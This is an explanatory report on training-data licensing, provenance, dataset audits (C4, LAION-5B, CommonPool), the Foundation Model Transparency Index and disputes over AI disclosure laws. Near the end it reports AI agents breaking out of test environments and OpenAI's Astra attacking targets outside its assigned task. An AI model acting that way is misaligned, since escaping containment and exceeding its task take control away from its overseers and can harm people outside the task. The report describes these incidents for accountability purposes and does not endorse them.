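| 35,000 answers from a commercial model | The provider's terms forbid using output to build competing models | The terms bind the volunteer, who accepted them, but perhaps not the company |

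The volunteer can license only what they own, which is at most the selection and arrangement of the examples and any new text. The Apache label can't remove the university's conditions. HelpDesk is non-commercial under the rule that Mahari and colleagues used, which applies the strictest licence to the whole dataset.

If HelpDesk records where each example came from, the company can remove the university's dialogues and keep 75,000 examples, or also remove the model's answers and keep 40,000. If the volunteer mixed the examples together without recording their sources, the company would have to download the originals and match them one by one. It would be easier to use the software firm's dataset instead of HelpDesk.

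The company might argue that it doesn't need the university's permission because American law allows some copying as "fair use". In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held in 2025 that training on books was fair use. But Mahari and colleagues argued in 2023 that this defence is weaker for datasets made specifically to train models, because the company would be using them for their original purpose. The university recorded its dialogues to train chatbots, which isn't why novelists write books. The EU has no fair-use rule, but it allows data mining under certain conditions, such as lawful access to the material.

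It is also unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adapted version of its data. If it does, the university's conditions could also apply to the model in the bank's chatbot. If it doesn't, they may apply only to the dataset, but the company would still have copied the dialogues for a commercial purpose.

The volunteer may have broken a contract by publishing the generated answers, although publishing a dataset isn't obviously the same as building a competing model. The company never accepted the provider's terms, but the provider might still claim copyright in the output or sue for unfair competition. It's hard to predict whether either claim would succeed. A court would also have to decide whether a bank's chatbot competes with a general-purpose model.

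All this assumes that the university owned the dialogues. If it had copied them from somebody's support forum, its licence might be no more valid than the volunteer's. Books3 had a similar problem, as it contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated under an MIT licence label. Several companies, including Anthropic, trained models on it. In *Bartz*, the court ruled that the training was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

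For now, the company should either ask the university for a commercial licence or leave out the university's dialogues. It should also have a lawyer read the model provider's current terms. It can use the software firm's 40,000 examples as long as it keeps the notices.

### Provenance records that software can read

An auditor has to reconstruct HelpDesk's history because the volunteer never wrote it down. A machine-readable provenance standard gives dataset makers a fixed set of fields to fill in. Software can then read those fields and, for example, keep a non-commercial dataset out of a commercial project.

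The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, developed one such standard. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, experts from 19 member companies proposed eight parts. These record the data's source, lineage and type, when and how it was generated, the legal rights attached to it, the privacy protection it needs, and its intended and prohibited uses. A record for the university's dialogues would list the university as the source, the Creative Commons licence under legal rights, and a restriction on commercial use. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* adds basic fields such as a unique identifier and the places where an organisation processes and stores the data.

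The standards body OASIS (2025) announced in March 2025 that it would develop the Alliance's work into a formal technical standard, with support from companies including Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter* set a target of publication by late 2025, but the work took longer. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a first committee draft, dated 7 May 2026, to public comment until 12 June.

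The evidence that the standard saves work comes from IBM, which helped write the standard. In an IBM test cited in the charter, the time needed to clear data for use fell by 58 per cent for other organisations' data and 62 per cent for IBM's own. But IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) acknowledges that other changes in technology and process contributed, so the standard's share of the saving is unknown.

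IBM's testers also improved an early question that asked whether a dataset was anonymised. Answering it correctly requires knowing several legal definitions, so they suggested asking instead which privacy tools the dataset's makers had used. Gebru and colleagues had likewise replaced legal questions with factual ones in their datasheet.

Even a well-designed field contains only what someone enters. If the HelpDesk volunteer wrongly enters "Apache 2.0", software will copy the error into every later collection, probably faster than people would. IBM found that public provenance information can be wrong or missing, and that staff then have to investigate by hand. A hash can verify that the file hasn't changed since it was uploaded, but not that the volunteer had the right to upload it. Jewitt and colleagues describe a related gap in software "bills of materials", which list a product's components.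 Two existing formats can represent the whole chain from dataset to application, but no tool fills them in automatically.

A new record also can't supply consent that nobody requested, or recover an origin that nobody noted before a merger. Correcting the record after training doesn't remove the data from the model's weights. The privacy professionals' association IAPP gives the example of Everalbum, which trained a facial recognition tool on photos users had uploaded to an app. The US Federal Trade Commission found that Everalbum had deceived those users and ordered it to delete its algorithms, partly because it couldn't show where it had obtained valid consent. Good records might have let Everalbum leave out the disputed photos before training.

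## Examining what a dataset contains

A dataset with a perfect licence record can still contain passports, test answers or illegal images. Auditors can find these only by searching the data itself, but there is too much for anyone to read. LAION-5B, an image dataset, has about 5.85 billion entries, and viewing one per second without a break would take 185 years. Auditors therefore use software for most of the search and check small samples by hand.

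| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting sources** | Software groups pages by web domain and estimates their language, date and country | Who wrote the page |
| **Finding duplicates and test questions** | Software compares hashes, or looks for shared runs of words | Paraphrases and translations |
| **Detecting personal data** | Software looks for names and for patterns such as card numbers | Unusual formats, and often languages other than English |
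| **Matching known illegal images** | Software compares image fingerprints with lists from child-protection organisations | Images that nobody has reported |
| **Checking by hand** | People read or view a sample | Anything too rare to turn up in the sample |

Duplicates matter because a model is more likely to memorise something it sees many times.

### C4, an early model for audits

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is one of the first audits of a web-scale text dataset. It examines C4, which contains about 156 billion tokens from 365 million English web pages. C4's makers started with one month's snapshot of Common Crawl and kept only pages that software rated at least 99 per cent likely to be English. They also removed very short pages, placeholder text, and any page containing a word on a list of "bad" words.

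Google's patent search supplied more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so Google had probably machine-translated many of them. Some older patents had also been digitized with text-recognition software, which introduces spelling mistakes. So three years before ChatGPT's release, a dataset meant to contain natural English already included a good deal of text produced by software.

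To estimate where pages came from, Dodge and colleagues located the servers hosting 175,000 of them. The United States hosted 51.3 per cent. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States. The true gap is probably smaller, because an Indian writer's website may be on an American server.

Dodge and colleagues then searched C4 for questions and answers from standard tests, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. In one test, the model summarises a news article in a sentence. C4 contained 15.5 per cent of the reference summaries, so a model trained on it could copy those instead of writing its own. In another test, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6 per cent of the sentences, which came from Wikipedia, but only 1.8 per cent of the questions. This overlap is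 less serious because the model had seen the material without the correct judgements.

Exact matching misses a question that someone has lightly edited. OpenAI had used a looser method for GPT-3, looking for shared runs of eight to 13 words. The looser method catches more edited copies but can also flag stock phrases.

Dodge and colleagues also examined the pages that C4's "bad words" filter had removed, by rebuilding the dataset without the filter and comparing the two versions. The filter had removed about 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. When they sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

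The filter also removed some people's writing much more often than others'. Based on software that estimates dialect, it removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English, 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so it may be unreliable on longer pages. In a small check by hand, though, Dodge and colleagues found nothing offensive or sexual in 22 per cent of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay". An auditor with only the finished dataset couldn't have discovered this, so Dodge and colleagues want dataset makers to document what they exclude.

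### Searching LAION-5B for illegal images

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl. The dataset contains links to images, each with a caption and a software-generated score for how likely the image is to be unsafe. Anyone training a model on it downloads the images from the original websites. Developers used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

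According to the AI Incident Database, somebody had already reported a suspicious caption on Hugging Face in August 2022, and a LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and the team had removed it. A tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a similar caption, encouraged David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory to investigate. Thiel published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* in December 2023.

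Thiel couldn't simply open the images, because American law doesn't allow researchers to go looking for such material. He designed the search so that his team never had to view or download it, as he explained in an interview (Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*):

1. The team took the entries with the highest unsafe scores and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA compares perceptual hashes, fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly alters an image, with those of known abuse images.
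2. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally look at them, to confirm the matches and remove any false ones.
3. Using the confirmed images as a starting point, the team searched the dataset for entries with similar content and sent those to PhotoDNA too. In one segment, the first pass had produced 27 matches, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.
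4. For images that weren't on any list, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the likeliest cases to the Canadian centre.
5. The team compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION-5B's own records with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

The search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30 per cent of the links the team checked no longer worked, so it could not examine some images that models had trained on. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be 30 to 50 per cent higher than he could measure, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times higher, but both of these figures are guesses.

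### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. It complained that it had learned of the findings only that day, from a journalist, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or longer. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. To find links to remove, it compared hashes it had computed in 2023 with lists from three organisations, without opening any images.

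| Source of the list | Image hashes on the list | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18, including one matching web address |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed only 2,236 links, presumably because some links were on more than one list. An auditor with only the British list would have found 18 links and might have concluded that the dataset was almost clean.

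LAION describes 2,236 as a strict upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images known to its partners. It matched exact hashes, so it would have missed resized copies of known images and any image nobody had reported. The total is therefore unknown, and the figure doesn't refute claims of many thousands, although LAION argues that it does. LAION is right that many of the 2,236 links were probably already dead, since child-protection organisations work to get this material taken down.

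Publishing a cleaned version risked helping people find abuse images, because anyone could have compared it with the old dataset and used the missing entries as a directory. Thiel had raised this problem in his interview with Hendrix and suggested removing much more than the illegal links. LAION did so by also removing other entries with high unsafe scores. The less strict of its two cleaned versions leaves out about 65 million entries, of which only about one in 29,000 was a suspected link to abuse material. People who still have the old dataset can now use the same comparison to clean their copies.

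Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that no central authority hosts the images in LAION's dataset, so nobody, including LAION, can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

The trained models were a bigger problem. Thiel estimated that thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version with light filtering. Runway, which had published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, removed it from there at the end of August 2024, eight months after his report, as part of what it called a "planned deprecation" (ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*). IEEE Spectrum found that it was still available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

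Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no general way to erase data from a language model after training. A developer can train a new model on clean data, but the old one remains in circulation.

Cleaning the data might not have stopped Stable Diffusion from producing abuse images. Thiel acknowledged in his report, as quoted by 404 Media, that a model can combine sexual content with ordinary pictures of children even if the abuse images in its training data have little effect. He suggested that dataset makers might have to leave out either explicit material or pictures of children. Repeated abuse images were still a serious problem because they could make a model more likely to reproduce the likeness of particular victims.

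### Why a random sample would have failed

Thiel looked where he expected to find abuse images. A random sample would have told him almost nothing.

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 random entries and finds no illegal images. If the true share of illegal images is *p*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)^10,000

This probability is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.03 per cent. The auditor therefore can't rule out rates up to about 0.03 per cent, which in a dataset of 5 billion entries would be 1.5 million illegal images. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* items contains no hits, the upper limit on the rate is 3 ÷ *n*.

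The 1,008 confirmed images in LAION-5B are about one in every 5.8 million entries. A random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them 99.8 per cent of the time. An auditor would need to sample about 17 million entries to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

A targeted search, like a developer's hard test cases, can't show how common something is, so Thiel can't extrapolate his results to the whole dataset. An auditor who wants to both find rare images and estimate their number could divide the dataset by risk score, check many entries from the high-risk part and a random sample from the rest, and weight the results. The estimate for the low-risk part would still have a wide margin of error, which could amount to many images in a dataset of billions.

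### Personal data in CommonPool

Random sampling works well for finding common content, which turned out to include personal data. In April 2023, researchers released DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions, as a successor to LAION-5B. They warned in its datasheet that it very probably contained sensitive data, and their download software blurs faces by default. They intended it for academic research, although its licence also allows commercial use.

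In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1 per cent of the DataComp CommonPool dataset, or 12.8 million entries. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates. One photograph showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

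Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data flagged government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and financial ones in about 1,800, but it often mistook random digits for these identifiers. Hong and colleagues therefore used it only to find candidates, and counted those they could confirm by eye.

Their count of résumés fell at each step. A search for words such as "resume" found 3,770 entries, and 3,634 of the images were still available. After the team removed illegible documents, obvious fakes and images that weren't résumés, 805 remained. They then looked for each person online and counted only the 168 résumés that shared at least three details, such as a job title, city and graduation year, with a public profile or news article.

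The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so 168 résumés scale up to an estimated 168,000. Hong and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 136,000 to 200,000, slightly wider than usual because they made several estimates at once. The interval accounts only for sampling error. The true number is probably higher, because the search used English words and some real people have no public profile. If all 805 legible résumés belonged to real people, the total would be about 800,000.

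The team used a separate sample of 100,000 images to test the face blurring. Amazon's face detector found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's own detector had found none. On inspection, 854 of these showed human faces, 357 were drawings and 234 were mistakes. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 109 million images with unblurred human faces, with an interval of 100 to 119 million.

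This estimate also leaves out faces that both detectors missed. But most of the 854 images contained faces smaller than 400 pixels (20 by 20), which would be hard to recognise. About a fifth of CommonPool's links had stopped working by April 2025, so anyone who downloaded it then would have received fewer faces than the estimate suggests. The 52 images that included a name and the 48 that showed a child are more worrying than the total.

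Blurring does not remove information stored in the image file. About 102,000 images in the main sample had location tags, and in a check of 5,000 of these, 28.6 per cent gave precise coordinates. At that rate, about 29,000 images in the sample and roughly 29 million in the whole dataset would reveal exactly where they were taken. About 6 per cent of the images with precise coordinates also had a person's full name in the file.

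People can do little themselves about their personal data in a dataset. Hong and colleagues traced one document with a social security number to a social media account in the person's own name, but CommonPool's copy came from a different website, so deleting the original post wouldn't have removed it. EU law protects personal data even when it is public, while California law exempts some information that people have made public themselves.

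### When nobody outside can see the data

Researchers could carry out all three audits because the datasets were open. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside the companies can check. Auditors of closed data have to work from what the developer discloses and how the model behaves.

Auditors can start with the summaries that the EU and California now require. If a developer lists its most heavily scraped domains, an auditor can use public copies of those sites to estimate what the developer might have collected. But the auditor can't learn from the summary exactly which pages the filters removed, and the C4 audit showed that these removals can matter a great deal.

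A model sometimes reproduces its training data. An auditor can give it the opening of an article and see whether it continues word for word. A long, distinctive match is strong evidence that the model trained on some copy of the text, though that copy may have been a quotation on another website. Hong and colleagues cite researchers who recovered more than a thousand training images from image generators, and others who extracted personal information from ChatGPT. If the model doesn't reproduce a text, the auditor learns very little, because models memorise only a small part of what they train on.

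Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular item was in the training data, even if the model doesn't reproduce it. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts each word of a text. A model tends to predict text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on, so unusually good predictions suggest the text was in the training data.

But a model also predicts clichés, legal boilerplate and famous quotations well, whether or not it trained on the particular document being tested. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on open models whose training data could be checked. In most settings, the methods did barely better than guessing. Some earlier successes had come from comparing old documents in the training data with newer ones outside it, which a test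 can tell apart by their dates and vocabulary without detecting membership.

Even a much better test would give only weak evidence about whether a model was trained on a particular book. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 novels that the developer had never used. An auditor can't measure that rate without similar texts that were definitely not in the training data, and for a closed model only the developer knows which those are. Many commercial services also don't reveal the word probabilities that the test needs.

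Open models allow a more direct method, which is to search the training data for the model's own words. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo language models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds long runs of words in OLMo's answers that also appear exactly in that data, and displays the documents that contain them. It does this in seconds by using an index of trillions of tokens.

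OLMoTrace searches the training data because, as Hohensinner and colleagues explain, a model's weights don't normally link back to its sources. If an OLMo model gives a wrong date, a user may find a web page in that data with the same mistake. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the error from that page, and the tool won't find a source that the model has paraphrased. Nobody can build a tool like this for a closed model without the developer's data.

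### What a lawsuit revealed about Anthropic's books

A court can order a company to hand over records that no auditor could obtain. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit three authors filed in August 2024, court-ordered disclosure revealed much more about the company's book collection than its public documents had.

In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic described the training data as a mix of public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from contractors and data it had generated itself. It didn't mention pirate libraries or say that it had scanned printed books.

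Outsiders already knew about Books3 because it had circulated openly. Judge William Alsup described far larger downloads in his June 2025 ruling. In 2021, an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and in 2022 the company had taken at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic later switched to buying printed books, often second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on them. It cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

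These details decided the legal outcome, because Alsup treated the scanning of purchased books as fair use, but not the pirated library. The $1.5 billion settlement covers about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each. The number of works is far smaller than the seven million downloads, partly because the downloads included duplicates and partly because a book had to meet conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office.

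The settlement also gave authors a searchable list of the books that Anthropic downloaded. Anthropic trained on selections from its library, so an author who finds her novel on the list knows that the company had a pirated copy, but she can't tell whether Anthropic used it to train any version of Claude.

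## How much developers disclose

The public learned of Anthropic's book downloads because authors sued the company. Outsiders usually know only what developers publish, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure how much developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have produced three editions since October 2023.

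### One hundred indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most recent edition, scored 13 companies on one flagship model each. The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each one it satisfies. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy, 30 cover the model itself, including tests and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release. To satisfy one indicator, for example, a company must disclose its five largest sources of licensed data, and for another, how many people use its products each month.

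Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on themselves against this list. Seven agreed, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each report independently and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions. The team then sent every company its scores and invited corrections. The replies raised the average score by almost ten points, so a good part of a company's score depends on whether it replies.

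A company earns a point for disclosing something specific, whether or not its practice is good or its statement is true. It can score 95 without fully answering 95 questions, because it can also earn some points by naming the supplier that holds the information or explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

### Whether transparency fell

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies scored** | 10 | 14 | 13 |
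| **Average score** | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| **Highest score** | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| **Who compiled the reports** | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
| **Indicators** | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Stanford announced the 2025 results under the heading *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). Several large companies did become less transparent, but the 17-point fall in the average makes the decline look larger than it was.

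Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only five or six points. Much of the rest of the overall fall comes from the change in companies, as the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, compared with 49 for the nine that returned. Even the smaller fall isn't an exact comparison, because Wan and colleagues made many indicators stricter. For example, a developer could earn a point in 2024 with almost any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

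The returning companies also moved in opposite directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells models to businesses, from 56 to 72. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. (In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Meta 28 and Anthropic 43, but only their other figures, 31 and 46, fit the average they report.)

Answers that companies stopped giving are better evidence of a decline than the averages. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta had previously disclosed that it used 16,000 chips of a particular type, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and the total hours of use. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how automated systems and human reviewers enforced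 its usage rules, but its card for o3, the model scored in 2025, had far less about enforcement.

The 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, covers models that were current in May 2025, before the new disclosure laws in California and the EU took effect. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's required summaries of training content to raise scores in 2026, and they wrote their data indicators to match the EU's template for those summaries.

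### The gaps by topic

The table shows the percentage of indicators that companies satisfied on selected topics in 2025. The average covers all 13 companies.

| Topic | Average | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of training data | 15 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usage | 25 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Computing power and energy | 26 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
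| Impact after release | 29 | 86 | 29 | 14 | 0 | 29 |
| How the company acquired its data | 31 | 100 | 25 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Risks | 32 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Capabilities | 40 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Release process | 69 | 100 | 75 | 63 | 50 | 63 |
| Acceptable use policy | 69 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Companies disclose most where disclosure protects them. A published list of forbidden uses helps a developer in court, and customers need to know when a model changes. But disclosing training data may help copyright holders who are suing. Wan and colleagues found that developers whose models are thought to use the most computing power were the least open about it.

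Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence that their safeguards worked, and none gave enough detail for anyone to reproduce it.

Small developers on Hugging Face omit different information. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Liang and colleagues found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. But a developer can fill in the training section with technical settings and never name a dataset. More recently, Jewitt and colleagues found that few models on the site have any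 declared training data.

Disclosure about usage has improved since the index came out, at least among a few companies. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI developers, reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (Partnership on AI, 2026). It rated the leading organisations' progress on sharing usage information as significant. It rated the other organisations' progress as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

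The leading developers publish what people use their models for and which jobs might be affected. Anthropic, for instance, had released an analysis of a million conversations. Partnership on AI concludes that the public now has more of this information than ever but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of most other misuse is unknown. The obstacle is probably not technical, since a developer that can sort a million conversations by occupation could presumably also count the ones in which its safeguards failed.

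### IBM at 95, xAI and Midjourney at 14

IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on what goes into a model. Across the whole index, it satisfied six indicators that no other company did. It was the only company to name its sources of licensed data. It also reported a total cost of about $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million for processing data.

IBM has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI does. Granite 3 8B is a small model, and IBM sells its models to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on them and want to know where the data came from. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, but this doesn't fully explain their scores, since Amazon also sells to businesses and scored 39. IBM's score is good evidence that a company can answer these questions and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that a company competing closely to build the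 most capable model could do so without putting itself at a disadvantage.

Wan and colleagues, rather than the companies, compiled the reports on xAI and Midjourney. This probably lowered both scores, because outside researchers can find only what is already public, while a company can reveal something new. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. To check whether the others were also less open, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as open weights or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the rest averaged 3.5. So the companies that didn't write reports were less open regardless of who compiled them, though by a smaller margin than in the overall scores.

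Even allowing for this, xAI earned some points for safeguards that apply when people use or build on its model, but none for disclosing the model's risks or built-in safeguards. Developers normally publish something on both when they release a model, and the researchers could have found it if xAI had done so.

### What outside pressure achieved

The 2024 edition is the best test of whether developers disclose more when asked. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. Six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, this time using reports requested from the companies. The companies disclosed information that had not been public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half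 of their points from new information.

Some of the new disclosures were valuable, such as the first figures from several companies on how much computing power they had used. Others took little effort, as when several companies merely confirmed that they had not paid people to create training data. This suggests that part of the earlier silence was neglect. Nobody had asked in a way that required an answer, and a published ranking gave staff a reason to find out.

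Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Microsoft, which writes transparency notes for its own customers, was among those that declined. One company replied that it didn't regard itself as an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although such companies took the top three places in the index.

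Companies have also become better at explaining why they won't answer. Wan and colleagues count 27 indicators for which Anthropic gave the same statement, that the information is proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing for example that competitors could combine a figure for computing power with other details to work out how it builds its models. This is a fair objection to disclosing everything at once, but a poor reason for not saying whether Google removes people's data from its training data when they ask, which its privacy policy also didn't explain.

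### How specific a training-data statement has to be

California's AB 2013 now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, the subject on which they disclosed least, according to the index. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted statements, while xAI is still challenging the law in court.

The index has a stricter standard than the law, so it helps to show what a useful statement would contain.

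| Subject | An answer that AB 2013 might allow | An answer that would earn points in the index |
|---|---|---|
| **Sources** | Public web pages, licensed data and user data | The five largest sources of each kind |
| **Size** | A general range | The actual size |
| **Licensed data** | Yes, some | The suppliers, and what the company paid or agreed to pay |
| **Synthetic data** | Yes, some | Where it came from, and what the company used it for |

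A statement made up of answers from the middle column would be about as informative as Anthropic's 2024 description of the data for Claude 3, which mentioned public information from the internet but not the pirate libraries. Readers would learn which categories of data the developer used, but an author or a newspaper couldn't use the statement to find out whether their work was included.

On 8 December 2025, OpenAI's copyright counsel told a panel of California legislators that they shouldn't make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). He pointed instead to OpenAI's contracts with news organisations. Those contracts help publishers large enough to negotiate one. In the index published the next day, OpenAI satisfied one of the 12 indicators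 on how developers acquire their data, while IBM satisfied all 12.

### Late, missing and very long documents

A system card helps deployers most on the day a model comes out, when they decide whether to adopt it. In 2025, developers published several important documents late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report, although its report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harmful request the model should refuse. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the index's point for testing risks before release and publishing the results at release.

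California has since banned large developers from releasing a new frontier model without a transparency report, and OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of release. Late disclosure is now more of a problem for incidents. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other companies have often taken weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments, and have sometimes done so only after independent researchers found out. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency even when it wasn't sure that an incident mattered.

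A system card's length is a poor guide to how much it discloses. Anthropic's cards can run to 150 pages and OpenAI's are long too, yet both companies scored zero in the index for disclosing computing power and the size and make-up of their training data. OpenAI's card for Astra describes dozens of tests but has only one sentence on the training data. A long card mainly shows that the company ran and chose to report many tests. Counting the answers to a fixed list of questions, as the index does, is a better measure.

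### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The most serious allegation of a missing disclosure concerns Astra. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires the company to follow it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI promises to assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September without mentioning a tier in any of the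 system cards.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53, and said it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

Astra's system card covers cybersecurity and biological weapons at length and rates the model in both under the Preparedness Framework. Risk tiers that only repeated those ratings would add little. But the framework has no category for loss of control, and the card gives no overall rating of that risk, though it includes relevant evidence, such as how often Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task. SB 53 names a model's escape from its developer's control as one of the causes of catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to summarise their assessments of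 such risks when they release a model.

OpenAI's description of the new framework also weakens the company's defence. OpenAI presented it at publication as a public document "focused on specific regulatory obligations", and named California's SB 53 as one of them. If OpenAI wrote this document to comply with SB 53, this is the document it has to follow.

Still, the missing tiers don't prove a violation. OpenAI may have assigned them internally, or included them in the confidential reports it sends to the EU's AI Office. That would be enough if the framework commits OpenAI only to assigning the tiers, not to publishing them. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by releasing the tiers for all three models. The maximum penalty would be small, at $3 million if each release counted as one violation.

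In February, OpenAI had already disputed a watchdog's claim that the company broke the same law with GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

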